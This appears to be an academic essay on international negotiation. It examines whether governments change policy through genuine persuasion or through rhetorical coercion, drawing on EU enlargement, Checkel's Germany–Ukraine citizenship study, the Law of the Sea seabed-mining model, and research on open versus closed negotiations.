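Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, go further than Schimmelfennig. They consider persuasion problematic in theory and hard to study in practice, and they suggest that scholars think of rhetoric as a means of coercion. In what they call rhetorical coercion, a speaker argues in front of an audience and leaves the opponent with no reply the audience would accept, so the opponent gives in regardless of what he privately thinks.

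Suppose the small state from the landmine example asks its larger neighbour, at a televised conference, how many children the mines on the border killed last year. The neighbour accepts those deaths because the mines save it two divisions of troops. Its voters would not tolerate that answer, so it signs the ban. Rhetorical entrapment works by quoting a government's earlier statements back at it. Here, the voters' likely reaction is enough to force the neighbour to sign, even if it has never said anything about mines.

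Whether this counts as coercion is debatable, because persuasion requires a listener who could have said no, and that is a matter of degree. The neighbour could refuse if the only consequence were some bad headlines, but it would hardly be free to if refusing would bring down its government. Many cases must lie in between.

In *Arguing With Law*, Bower applies a similar idea to the American campaign to exempt its citizens from the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. He assumes that governments would rather persuade their opponents, because agreement lasts longer, but will settle in the short term for making the opposing position impossible to defend. The United States combined pressure with legal arguments, which let opponents reply that it had the law wrong and was being hypocritical. The UN Security Council gave way for a time but granted much narrower exemptions than the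 United States had sought, and the American claim never won lasting acceptance.

This suggests a simple test, which is whether the new policy survives once the pressure eases. A government that returns to its old policy as soon as that happens was probably never convinced. But a policy's survival doesn't show that the government was persuaded. Eight of the Central and Eastern European applicants joined the EU in 2004, so a policy can last for many years even if entrapment produced it.

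### What the tests can rule out

Researchers have devised several other tests for persuasion. Enlargement is a useful case for checking them because, if Schimmelfennig is right about it, a good test should not detect persuasion there.

One approach is to compare what officials say in public with what they say in private. Checkel reasoned that someone pretending to be convinced would probably give different reasons to different audiences, and that someone merely copying others would have few reasons to give. This comparison should catch careless pretence, but Moravcsik (2001), in *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds*, doubts that it catches much else. In his experience, opportunists are often the most skilled at inventing a plausible ideological cover. He also cites Robert Putnam's 1973 study as evidence that politicians who can justify themselves by a coherent set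 of principles are no more likely to act on them.

Moravcsik's more important objection is that even a sincere belief may not be the cause of a policy. His example is Charles de Gaulle, who appears to have believed that he based French policy towards Europe on high principle, and who convinced his associates and foreign leaders of it. Moravcsik argues, in a reading of the sources that he calls revisionist, that French commercial interests determined the policy, and that de Gaulle's predecessors and successors pursued the same interests. If so, a researcher could have interviewed de Gaulle repeatedly, received consistent and honest answers, and still been wrong about why France acted as it did. The researcher would have learned more by considering whether a president with other beliefs would have done the same.

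Checkel also proposed to interview the same officials repeatedly. This can show roughly when an official changed her mind, and so whether she did it before or after she heard the argument. A single interview years later can't do this reliably, because people forget, as many of the diplomats who spoke to Ulbert and colleagues had. But other things also happen between interviews, and the official may not know whether the argument or something else changed her mind.

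Ulbert and colleagues looked for changes in a delegation's reasons, which can reveal more than changes in its position. A government that signs a landmine ban to keep its naval base can go on believing, and even saying, that mines are useful. If it starts to talk about civilian casualties that it never mentioned before, an argument may have persuaded it. An explicit admission that the other side is right on some point is better evidence, provided that no outside event explains it. Ulbert and colleagues also suggest that parties who all give the same reasons for an agreement have probably reached a consensus, while parties who give different reasons have probably struck a compromise. Nicole Deitelhoff later looked for changes in reasons by coding speeches from the talks on the International Criminal Court.

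The test of shared reasons can mistake self-interest for persuasion. In 1997 the European Commission proposed starting EU membership negotiations with only five of the ten applicants. Denmark, Italy and Sweden all objected that the EU must not draw a new dividing line across Europe. But Italy particularly wanted Bulgaria and Romania to join, while Denmark and Sweden wanted the Baltic states. On Schimmelfennig's reading, they had found a respectable argument for their separate interests. The test can also miss real persuasion, because different arguments may convince two governments of the same policy.

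Another sign that Ulbert and colleagues looked for is a result that goes against the wishes of the powerful. Such a result rules out the simplest explanation, that the strong got what they wanted. In the EU, nine governments gave way to three others and to a group of applicants with almost no bargaining power, even though any of the nine could have vetoed the accession treaties. The test rightly indicates that arguments mattered there, but it can't distinguish convincing an opponent from cornering him. It would also miss any case in which a powerful state persuaded a weaker one, so the case of Bush and Gorbachev could not have passed it.

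The last approach is to rule out every other possible cause of the policy change, above all side payments and changes at home. Schimmelfennig finds no sign that the states pushing for enlargement compensated those resisting it, since accession talks opened before anyone could calculate what the necessary reforms would cost. He also rules out pressure from voters, since only Hungary and Poland had majority support in opinion polls across the member states. Having excluded payments, threats and elections, he still attributes the result to shame and reputation, so passing this test doesn't establish persuasion either.

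A state can adopt a new policy because voters replaced the people in charge, without anybody changing their mind. Moravcsik raises this possibility, along with two others, about the spread of free-market ideas in Europe since 1980. Countries may have chosen leaders who already believed in free markets, new technology may have changed both the ideas and the policies, or politicians may have spread the ideas afterwards to justify what they had already done. In each case, the politicians could still have sincerely believed the ideas. He adds that the people involved may not see the incentives behind their own decision, so a researcher who reconstructs their conversations won't find them. That is a fair warning, but somebody could give it about any decision, so critics who suspect a hidden incentive should have to name it and show that it changed at the right time.

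Moravcsik shows that researchers can't infer persuasion just because the conditions for it were present. He pairs each of Checkel's five conditions with a rationalist equivalent that predicts the same observations. For example, a speaker who argues seriously may succeed because she also offers side payments or commits to a sacrifice that shows she means what she says. A private meeting may succeed because it strengthens the groups that already favour agreement. Checkel replied that researchers can use the conditions to decide where to look for persuasion, and interviews and documents to establish whether it occurred. That seems right, but it means that any finding of persuasion depends on the interviews and documents.

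### Can anyone know?

Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, argues that nobody can observe genuine persuasion or know that it has happened, however much evidence they have. As a result, she argues, scholars who claim to find it end up relying on their own view of which argument was better. She is criticizing the theory that Risse and others took from Habermas, in which the better argument deserves to win and wins because of its merit.

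Suppose one government gives up its landmines after hearing about maimed children, and another leaves a human rights treaty after hearing about national sovereignty. The records of the two decisions might look exactly alike, but a scholar who supports both the landmine ban and the human rights treaty will be tempted to say that the first government was persuaded and the second was pressured. Hanrieder argues that apparently objective standards, such as whether a principle could apply to everyone, only disguise this sort of judgement. She thinks research on arguing has come to treat moral debate, which ought to be open-ended, as a tool for making governments comply with norms fixed in advance. She wants scholars to study how people justify themselves in practice instead of looking for better arguments.

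There is some reason to take the charge of bias seriously. The three negotiations in which Ulbert and colleagues were most confident that argument had changed preferences produced a ban on landmines, a convention against child labour and a court for war criminals. Many academics welcomed all three. The findings may be correct, but we would also expect them if Hanrieder's objection were right.

Her objection is strongest against theories that require the better argument to win. If persuasion only requires that some argument changed the listener's mind, scholars don't have to judge whether the argument was good. They still can't observe the listener's mind, but courts can't observe an intention to kill either, and they convict people of murder on the strength of letters, timing and behaviour. Historians sometimes have comparable evidence about governments. In the British papers on the Genocide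 Convention, officials explained to each other, and not to the public, why they were changing their advice. Such papers don't give certainty, but they can make one explanation much more likely than another.

Bower, citing Hanrieder, avoids the difficulty by studying public argument, which can affect what governments do whether or not they believe it. This is a sensible way to explain outcomes, but it is less helpful to a diplomat who needs to know whether a foreign government now agrees with her or is looking for a way out.

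Ulbert and colleagues had faced a version of this problem some years earlier and had given up trying to establish negotiators' motives. They argue that even a strategic delegate has to show that he is truthful and open to a better argument if he wants to shape an agreement rather than just block it. Risse called this "argumentative entrapment". Ulbert and colleagues report several cases in which powerful states moved towards the arguments of weaker ones.

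This is a good reason not to dismiss a debate just because the speakers are calculating. It is a weaker answer to Hanrieder, who raises a difficulty about the listener as well. The brakemen also replied seriously, arguing for deepening the Community first, and they lost the argument, but as far as anyone can tell they were not convinced. A powerful state that moves towards a weaker state's argument may not have been convinced either.

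Johnston (2005), in *Conclusions and Extensions*, argues that people who have been persuaded may behave more strategically afterwards, precisely because they have become true believers. An official newly convinced that mines must be eliminated may trade favours and embarrass her colleagues to achieve that. Her tactics don't show that she was never persuaded, just as de Gaulle's sincerity doesn't show that principle drove his policy.

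### A checklist

The answers to the following questions don't add up to a score. The first and sixth questions deserve the most weight, because enlargement would look like persuasion if judged by several of the others.

1. Did the government also give ground on related matters where nobody could hold it to its word?
2. Did its officials give the same reasons in private as in public, in repeated interviews or in papers from the time?
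3. Did their reasons change along with their position, soon after they heard the argument?
4. Did the result go against the wishes of the stronger side?
5. Can we exclude side payments, threats, a change of government and pressure from voters?
6. Could the government have refused and given a reason that its audience would have accepted?
7. Did the new policy last after the pressure eased?
8. Would we accept the same evidence as proof of persuasion if the government had moved in the opposite direction?

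## Are states easier to persuade on new and uncertain issues?

Checkel, Johnston, and Ulbert and colleagues all expect argument to work better when the listener faces something new or uncertain. This is plausible, since a government that hasn't made up its mind has less to give up. But "new and uncertain" can mean at least four things, and an issue may fit some of them without fitting the others.

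In the 1970s governments negotiated over who could mine the deep ocean floor and on what terms. The issue was new because nobody had mined there commercially. A delegate who had spent her career on fishing rights might be inexperienced, and even an experienced delegate might be uncertain about facts such as how much a mine would earn. A government might also be uncertain about its own interests. If it exported nickel but imported copper, and the ocean floor held both, it might not know whether it wanted the mines to succeed.

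A government can be in one of these situations without being in the others. In 1990, for example, Germany's place in Europe was an old issue and Gorbachev was no novice, but he seems to have been unsure which arrangement would best serve Soviet security.

Scholars have tended to merge the four. *Sanctions, Social Learning and Institutions* (Checkel 1999) has one hypothesis about crises and policy failures and another about novel and uncertain environments, but Checkel combined them two years later. Ulbert and colleagues put uncertainty about the problem and about one's own interests into a single hypothesis. In the 1999 paper, Checkel also asked whether researchers could identify a crisis before people changed their minds, rather than only afterward. The same worry applies to novelty, because almost any issue looks new if described narrowly enough.

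### Novices in Kyiv, veterans in Bonn

The best-known evidence about inexperience comes from Checkel's comparison of Germany and Ukraine. In the 1990s the Council of Europe promoted more inclusive ideas of citizenship through treaties on national minorities (1994) and nationality (1997). A government that followed them would protect minority languages and schooling, be more tolerant of dual citizenship, and make it easier for immigrants to become citizens.

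Checkel interviewed 85 people who had taken part in the policy debates, some of them twice. He asked them to describe their dealings with others as coercion, bargaining, emulation or persuasion, and to rank these descriptions. He compared their answers with press coverage, specialist publications and confidential Council of Europe documents.

Germany's citizenship law dated from 1913 and defined Germans largely by descent. Immigrants had to give up their old citizenship to become German, which many were unwilling to do. The Interior Ministry official responsible for the subject had worked on it for many years. Checkel found little sign that the European norms had changed the minds of senior politicians. Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in the autumn of 1997, but a few younger Christian Democrats said that talking to immigrant groups had made them reconsider.

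German campaigners did use the norms, mainly to pressure politicians. Activists in Berlin collected more than a million signatures for dual citizenship and told people that Germany was an international exception. The leader of a Turkish immigrant organisation was thrilled to have "additional ammunition" when Checkel showed him the draft nationality treaty. The law changed in 1999, after voters replaced Kohl's coalition with Social Democrats and Greens. Checkel thinks a new generation of politicians and lobbying by well-organised groups explain most of the reform.

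Ukraine had been independent only since 1991. Moscow had made the major decisions in Soviet times, so the new state had few experienced officials. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's office, had been an academic studying constitutional law and local self-government. Boris Tarasyuk, the first deputy foreign minister, headed a commission on Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe. The commission met repeatedly in private over two years. Tarasyuk had no clear preferences on minority rights and used the commission to collect advice from Ukrainians and foreigners. Council of Europe experts discussed the issues calmly with Ukrainian officials and did not lecture them.

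Ukraine's law on minorities borrowed from the European Convention on Human Rights, and its 1996 constitution adopted a civic idea of citizenship that does not depend on ethnic descent. Most of the people Checkel interviewed about these changes chose persuasion over bargaining as the better description. Chaliy spoke of "changing people's minds" and gave much the same account in his own articles and reports.

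Checkel anticipates the objection that Ukraine was courting Europe as a counterweight to Russia. He says much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, when Ukrainians were still debating neutrality and had not yet elected President Leonid Kuchma, under whom the country sought closer ties with the West. But Tarasyuk's commission existed to get Ukraine into the Council of Europe, so its members had a reason to adopt the Council's standards even if they found them unconvincing.

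The dates are also a problem for Checkel. Ukraine's parliament passed an inclusive citizenship law in October 1991 and the minorities law in June 1992, but the commission began work only in June 1993. Its discussions may help explain the constitution and later amendments, but they can't explain the original choice.

Chaliy is also an imperfect example of a novice. He was new to government, but he was a constitutional lawyer whom Checkel describes as liberal-minded, and he surrounded himself with people open to European norms. He may already have agreed with much of what the experts told him. That would still fit Checkel's hypothesis, which requires only that the listener have few beliefs that contradict the message. But then the case may show that people readily accept arguments that suit their existing views, which Ulbert and colleagues call resonance, rather than that inexperience makes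 people easier to persuade.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of inexperience, because Ukraine's novices also met in private and heard from respected speakers who did not lecture them, while German politicians had settled views and faced public pressure every day. Checkel acknowledges that two cases can't separate his five hypotheses, and calls the cases "plausibility probes", a first check on whether a theory deserves a proper test. The cases do cast some doubt on the idea that a new issue is enough to make states open to persuasion. The Council of Europe's treaties were as new to Germany as to Ukraine, so their newness can't explain why the two governments responded so differently.

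Ukraine's record soon got worse. By the end of the 1990s the Council of Europe saw the country as a somewhat troublesome member, with disputes over the Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language, prisons and the death penalty. Checkel thinks the officials neglected to create the bureaucracy that the new policies needed, because power was centralised and they had little reason to worry about pressure from outside the government. He does not think they had gone back to their earlier views.

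Checkel's explanation may be right, but we would see the same thing if Ukraine had adopted the standards to gain admission and then lost interest. Even if he is right, the concentration of power that helped the Council's experts change policy also made the new policy easy to neglect. The experts had to convince only a handful of people, but few others in Ukraine could insist that the government carry out what those people had agreed to.

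### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Ulbert and colleagues found that uncertainty was neither necessary nor sufficient for arguments to have an effect in the multilateral negotiations they studied. It wasn't necessary because, in at least three of the negotiations, important governments changed their preferences without having been unsure of their interests. In the talks on landmines and child labour, for example, new evidence about causes changed the preferences of governments that had held firm views for years.

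It wasn't sufficient because experts could get a hearing without having an effect. Governments that did not understand a problem often turned to experts, which gave knowledge brokers an opening, but the rules and organisation of the talks determined which experts could use it. Governments that asked for advice also did not always intend to act on it. Ulbert and colleagues observe that consulting experts can be a kind of symbolic politics, in which "doing studies" takes the place of a decision.

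This finding contradicts Checkel less directly than it seems to. He claims that uncertainty makes persuasion more likely, which can be true even if uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Smoking, for example, makes lung cancer far more common, though many smokers never get it and some nonsmokers do. Testing Checkel's claim would require comparing how often argument succeeds with uncertain governments and with confident ones, and Ulbert and colleagues had too few cases for that. Their results rule out the stronger claim that uncertainty is necessary or sufficient, which few scholars hold, but leave Checkel's open.

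The point about studies is a stronger objection, because it suggests that uncertainty also makes persuasion harder. A government that dislikes a proposal usually needs a reason for opposing it that its audience will accept. The opponents of EU enlargement struggled to find one. On an uncertain issue, a government always has an acceptable reason, which is that nobody knows enough yet. It can agree with the goal, praise the speaker and pay for research without changing its policy.

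If a study is cheap and delay does little harm, a sensible government will wait for the results before committing itself. From outside, it is hard to tell a government that wants to learn from one that wants to avoid the question. One useful sign is whether the government says beforehand which results would change its policy. For example, a ministry could promise to support a ban if the study finds that mines delay an attacker by less than a day, rather than welcome further research without committing to anything.

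### A model of a mine

The Law of the Sea talks are a better case for studying factual uncertainty, because the governments knew fairly well what they wanted. From 1973 to 1982, a UN conference negotiated a comprehensive treaty on the oceans. One of the hardest subjects was mining manganese nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds, while the United States wanted its companies to be free to mine. Any agreement on payments depended on what a mine would cost and earn, and there were no working mines to learn from.

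In the late 1970s a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, built a computer model of the technology and economics of a deep-sea mine. The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, made its use in negotiations famous. According to *Law of the Sea Conference*, part of LitCharts' study guide to the manual, India demanded that companies pay a fee for mining rights, the United States refused, and the two sides compromised after looking at the MIT model.

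According to the manual, the model showed the Indian delegate that the initial fee he wanted, payable years before a mine earned anything, would make it almost impossible for a company to mine. The Americans had relied mostly on mining companies for information, and the model showed them that companies could afford some initial fee. India still wanted revenue and the United States still wanted its companies to mine, but each found that its position was a poor way to get what it wanted.

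Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, write that the simulation helped bring about consensus in the talks. They think negotiators who build a model together discuss how the parts of a problem are connected instead of defending positions, discover which of their private assumptions are unrealistic, and get on better. Nyhart was not a neutral judge, because the project was his own, and they present these benefits as hypotheses, not research findings.

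The model may also have worked because it gave delegates an excuse to compromise. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, studied four policy negotiations that used models. He found that models could help people learn, provided that they appeared independent and credible. They could also allow adversaries to be "convinced" to abandon entrenched positions without "conceding" anything to their opponents (his quotation marks). A delegate who already wanted to compromise could say that the model had changed his mind, which is less embarrassing than admitting that he gave in to the other side.

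It is difficult to rule out that the two delegations were already looking for a dignified way to compromise and the model gave them one. The model moved both sides, so it did not simply help one of them, but both would also have moved if they had only wanted an excuse. The details in *Getting to Yes* suggest real learning, because the Indian delegate asked what his own proposal would do and the answer gave him a specific reason to drop it. Delegates' private notes from before and after the demonstration would be much better evidence.

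If the delegates did learn something, the episode fits the political scientist Christian Grobe's functional persuasion theory. Grobe argues, against the constructivists, that arguments change a government's bargaining position only by changing its beliefs, while its underlying preferences stay the same.

Grobe's theory implies that the different kinds of uncertainty should affect persuasion differently. Evidence about a mining fee's effects can persuade a government that is unsure of them, but not one that already knows them, even if its delegate is inexperienced. The theory also implies that persuasion should not change what a government ultimately wants.

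The seabed case fits this theory well because the dispute was about money and a model could calculate the answer. Ukraine's choice of a civic definition of citizenship fits less easily, since no calculation shows who ought to count as Ukrainian. A defender of Grobe could reply that Ukrainian officials wanted a stable state and came to believe that an inclusive law would help to produce one. The defender may be right, but would need evidence that the officials reasoned this way. Otherwise the theory could explain any case by naming a more general goal that stayed the same. Ulbert and colleagues found that new causal knowledge and new moral descriptions of the problem appeared together in the landmine and child labour talks, so those cases can't settle the dispute over the theory either.

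The seabed agreement did not survive a change of government in Washington. A week before the March 1981 conference session, at which delegates expected to finish the treaty, the State Department announced that the United States would first review the whole text. A few days later, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981), the new Reagan administration fired its acting chief negotiator, George Aldrich, and some of his colleagues. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius 1984) describes the sophisticated agreement negotiators reached on the finances of mining and how the United States rejected the results.

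Britain, West Germany and Italy rejected the seabed rules in 1982, as did the United States. Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, look for the reason in how these governments wanted decisions about the seabed to be made. Who should have power over the mines is a question that a model of costs and revenues can do little to answer. Sebenius had warned in 1982 that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

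So the model may well have changed what the delegates believed about fees without making the treaty acceptable to the officials who later took charge in Washington. Those officials had not taken part in the earlier talks, and they had objections that the model did not address. Diplomats still use such models to inform talks about fees. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that delegates at a March 2026 meeting of the International Seabed Authority heard a presentation of an updated model of costs, revenues and taxes while considering what mining contractors should pay.

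### What happens when researchers brief officials

Historical cases leave it unclear whether the evidence changed anyone's mind, because governments choose when to consult experts and which ones to believe. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving information to randomly chosen officials and not to others. The best examples come from domestic policy.

Jonas Hjort and three co-authors ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, which they published in 2021 as *How Research Affects Policy*. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and revised their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more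 likely to send such letters.

About one in ten of the informed municipalities adopted the policy because of the information, which is a large effect for a single briefing. The conditions were close to ideal for persuasion by evidence. The mayors already wanted to collect taxes, the letters were cheap, and the researchers had no obvious stake in the matter. The mayors lacked a particular fact about what worked, but taxation was not a new issue and they were not necessarily new to it.

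In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that officials also make systematic mistakes with evidence. They showed the results of development studies to policymakers, practitioners and researchers. Participants revised their beliefs more when a programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. If diplomats behave the same way, it will be harder to convince a government that its favourite policy is failing than that a new one works, even when the evidence is equally strong.

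Neither experiment involved a foreign government with its own interests. A mayor has little reason to suspect that a team of economists wants to weaken her town, but a defence ministry has good reason to question a rival's motives for offering it a study. The Brazilian result shows that officials can change policy because of evidence, but it is a poor guide to how often diplomats will do so.

### Which kind of uncertainty helps?

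The best-supported claim is that governments are easier to persuade when they are uncertain about facts, but this seems to hold only under fairly narrow conditions. The government must already have a goal that the facts bear on, as the Brazilian mayors and the seabed negotiators did. A source that all sides trust must also be able to give an answer before the talks end. If nobody can settle the facts in time, reluctant governments can use the uncertainty as a good excuse to commission another study.

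The case that inexperienced officials are easier to persuade is weaker. The main example is Ukraine, where inexperience coincided with closed meetings, trusted experts and the prospect of membership, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Persuading novices also may not have a lasting effect. By Bayes' rule, if one study can move a new official from doubt to even odds, an equally strong study on the other side can move her back. She may also leave her post. Ukrainian campaigners welcomed the appointment of a fellow campaigner, Serhiy Holovaty, as justice minister in 1995, but he lost the job within two years.

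Newness has no clear effect of its own. The newness of the seabed issue mattered because it left people ignorant of the costs, but mayors were just as ignorant about taxation, which is an old issue. New issues may also be easier because fewer ministries and companies will have built their plans around the existing policy, though none of these studies tests that.

The evidence is weakest that uncertainty about their own interests makes states easier to persuade, although this kind of uncertainty would matter most to constructivists. Ulbert and colleagues found that governments could be persuaded without it. The strongest example in its favour is again Ukraine, where, according to Checkel, the elite was puzzled about what it meant to be Ukrainian. Few negotiations begin with a government still deciding who its citizens are. Such a government can't fall back on an established national interest,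 because its decision helps determine whose interests count.

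## Does argument work better in private or in public?

Checkel lists private talks among his five conditions for persuasion. The commission that prepared Ukraine's entry to the Council of Europe met in private, and he thinks this helped the experts persuade its members. The political theorist Jon Elster, by contrast, thinks argument can work well when negotiators have to justify themselves to the public.

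### Thinking aloud and being overheard

Suppose a journalist asks the neighbour's delegate whether landmines protect the border. He has to give his government's answer, because if he admits to some doubt, newspapers will report that the government is wavering and his minister may replace him. In a closed meeting he can mention the doubt, hear what the others think, and drop it if it leads nowhere. As Ulbert and colleagues summarise Checkel's view, people take a considerable risk when they expose their interests to argument, so in front of an audience they tend to fall back on ritual speeches.

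Elster's mechanism, which he calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", works even on a delegate who has no doubts and no wish to learn. Such a delegate can rarely defend a selfish interest in public, so he has to present it as good for everybody. He may want to keep landmines because they are cheaper than soldiers, but he will say that they save civilian lives. Other delegates can then cite casualty figures that contradict him, and he has to find another reason or give way.

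This is close to the rhetorical entrapment that opened the EU to its eastern neighbours, and as an account of persuasion it has the same weakness. Checkel objects that nobody has explained how speakers come to believe arguments they first used strategically, or shown that they ever do. He has similar doubts about a study by Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, which suggests that politicians who talk about human rights in public eventually come to mean what they say. James Fearon has suggested that psychological mechanisms might cause this change, and Checkel replies that supporters of the idea should name the mechanisms and look for evidence of them.

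Checkel's mechanism has a gap too, because privacy makes both argument and bargaining easier. It lets a delegate admit his doubts, but it also lets him say frankly that the mines save money and ask what the others will offer him to give them up.

### Why a watched negotiator postures

David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door* (2004) makes the best-known formal case against open talks. In his model, two representatives negotiate on behalf of their publics, and neither public is sure that its representative shares its views. Only the representatives know the minimum each public would accept. Each representative cares about the resulting policy and about whether people at home will conclude that she was biased.

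A made-up example shows how these assumptions lead to trouble. The small state wants its neighbour to clear mines from the border, and its delegate can ask for clearance within five years or ten. Half the time, the neighbour's voters would tolerate five. The rest of the time, a demand for five ends the talks and only ten is possible. The delegate knows which situation she is in, but her own voters do not. They think there is a 30 per cent chance that she is too friendly with the neighbour, in which case she would always ask for ten. A loyal delegate would ask for five when she could get it and for ten when she couldn't.

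Now the voters watch her ask for ten. A friendly delegate would do this every time and a loyal one half the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she is too friendly is:

> 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The voters' suspicion has risen from 30 to 46 per cent, though she may only have been realistic. If she had asked for five, it would have fallen to zero. A delegate who cares enough about her reputation will therefore posture, asking for five even when she knows the neighbour has to refuse. A delegate who is friendly to the neighbour has the same incentive, so eventually every delegate asks for five. Voters then learn nothing from the demand, and their suspicion returns to 30 per cent. Delegates still can't ask for ten without looking soft, so half of all talks fail.

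When negotiations are private, voters see only the treaty. If several countries negotiated it, its terms reveal little about any one delegate. Suppose that even a loyal delegate would return with a ten-year deadline 90 per cent of the time. Seeing that deadline would then raise the voters' estimate of the chance that their delegate is disloyal only from 30 to 32 per cent, so the delegate would have little reason to wreck the talks to avoid it.

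Secrecy also has a drawback, because a friendly delegate can settle for ten years when five were available. This would happen 15 per cent of the time in the two-country example. Whether that is worse than losing half the treaties depends on how much the voters mind waiting. In Stasavage's model, openness also makes representatives pay more attention to what their publics want. He finds support for his hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should meet in public, and in a more recent one over opening the EU's Council of Ministers.

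Negotiators can posture even when voters don't suspect them of disloyalty. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, voters doubt their negotiator's skill, and when they can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to hide their weakness.

Nobody in these bargaining models changes her mind about mines, but the same reasoning applies to a delegate who wants to admit that the other side has a point. Voters who did not hear the evidence can't tell whether she has learned something or is too friendly to the other side. The reasoning also implies that some people can concede in public more safely than others. If the voters had put the chance that she was too friendly at 2 per cent, asking for ten years would have raised it only to about 4. A general with a long record of defending the border could admit that mines are useless at much less risk than a young diplomat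 who studied in the neighbour's capital.

### What happened when the EU published its records

Openness can also help negotiators agree, depending on what the public gets to see. Hagemann and Franchino (2016), in *Transparency vs efficiency*, examined bluffing in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. A government proposes an amendment and threatens to vote down the whole law without it. A "strong" government would carry out the threat, while a "weak" one would vote for the law anyway, and the other governments can't tell which they are facing.

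Suppose a weak government gets a payoff of 10 if the others accept its amendment and 6 if the law passes unamended, and that drafting the amendment lowers its payoff by 1. It can then gain from bluffing only if taking a public stand lowers its payoff by less than 3. A remark to reporters lowers it very little, but a position in the official record lowers it more because colleagues will remember that position when the government backs down. If the loss exceeds 3, only strong governments make the threat, and the others can safely believe them.

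Where governments bluff often and lose little by it, the others have to call some of the bluffs. Sometimes they will reject an amendment from a government that meant what it said, and the law will fail. If 60 per cent of governments are weak, taking a public stand reduces a government's payoff by 1, and the others value the amended law half as much as the original, the model predicts that the law will fail one time in five.

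Hagemann and Franchino compared this with the Council's legislative record from 1999 to 2014 and interviewed 23 politicians and senior officials. The number of laws passed fell after the EU admitted new members in 2004 and 2007 and after the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, but not when new transparency rules came in. The average time from proposal to adoption dropped from 24 months in 1999–2004 to 17 months in 2009–2014. Governments also put more dissent on record, with "no" votes or abstentions on about 16 per cent of laws in the first four years and close to 35 per cent in the last four.

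They acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of transparency because too much else was changing. For example, the EU institutions had agreed to try to pass more laws at first reading, which could have sped up lawmaking by itself. Their evidence is still hard to reconcile with the claim that publicity generally halts negotiations.

Several of their interviewees made an exception for laws that were important to a government and needed unanimity, where they thought public records could make agreement harder. Over 85 per cent of the Council's legislation now passes by qualified majority, so a minister can vote against a law to please his voters without stopping it. Where every delegate's consent is required, the same vote would block the agreement. Most negotiations between states are closer to this exception than to the Council's usual lawmaking.

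Publishing only how governments voted leaves officials free to think aloud beforehand, whereas broadcasting their discussions does not. The Council's legislative deliberations are now broadcast live, according to *Negotiating with your mouth full*. This makes them closer to the open-door case in Stasavage's model, at least for what ministers choose to say on camera.

### Where officials argue most

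Daniel Naurin, a political scientist, tested Elster's idea on business lobbyists. In *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), he chose them because they are presumably the most market-minded people in politics, so if publicity can make them appeal to the public interest, it should work on almost anyone. *Backstage behaviour* (2007) compares how lobbyists acted in public and private settings in Sweden and the EU. Hagemann and Franchino cite him as concluding that publicity made negotiations less efficient and brought only limited improvements in policy. That is discouraging for advocates of openness, though slower negotiations could still contain better arguments.

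Naurin later studied diplomats. For *Most Common When Least Important* (2010), he surveyed member states' representatives in the Council's working groups, the committees of national officials that first discuss a proposal in the Council, about how much they argued and how much they bargained. Arguing was common, but much more so in some groups than in others. It was most common in intergovernmental policy areas, such as foreign policy, where member states keep more control, and among the most powerful and best-connected representatives. In *Safe Enough To Argue* (2007), an earlier version of the study, he concludes that people argue when they feel confident and in control of the situation, and that coercion or the risk of losing something by the outcome pushes them towards bargaining.

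These results make it harder to attribute good discussions to privacy. The working groups all meet in private, so privacy can't explain why some of them argue more than others. If governments also tend to leave unimportant subjects to private committees, a researcher who compares private talks with public ones will partly be comparing low-stakes talks with high-stakes ones.

Checkel's study of two Council of Europe committees points to the same conclusion. In the early 1990s the organisation set up one committee of experts on nationality and another on national minorities, both made up of government representatives and specialists. In the nationality committee, whose subject Checkel calls "rather hum-drum, boring", members tried to persuade each other, and at least two of them seem to have fundamentally rethought their views. In the minorities committee, members traded concessions from fixed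 positions for five years and hardly tried to persuade anyone. Neither committee was a public forum, but outside politics had affected the minorities committee. War had broken out in Bosnia, and at one of the first sessions France and Turkey both declared that they had no national minorities and would not reconsider.

Naurin's finding about power has two possible explanations. Secure people may argue because they can safely admit a mistake, or because they expect to get their way whatever anyone says. His survey measured how people talk, not whether they change their minds, so it can't distinguish between the two. *Making a common foreign policy* (2009) describes one case that supports the first explanation, the more hopeful one for persuasion. EU governments started with different preferences on a maritime labour convention but agreed on common positions in every area of it. The paper attributes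 this to reasons that the members accepted as legitimate, not to threats and promises.

### Who is listening, and does it matter what they think?

Ulbert and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in the multilateral negotiations they studied and could neither confirm nor reject them. Near the end of conferences, secretariats often sent the most disputed passages to a small group that met behind closed doors, and the group usually returned with a text. But the researchers rarely knew whether its members had reached that text by arguing or simply by striking a deal. In the talks on the International Criminal Court, private meetings proved rather useless, and arguments had more influence when an interested public was watching.

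Opening up talks can also change which arguments people hear, because it can let in campaigners whom a closed meeting would keep out. Once campaigners against landmines gained access to a new negotiating forum, it became easier to treat mines as a humanitarian problem, and governments reconsidered how useful the weapons were.

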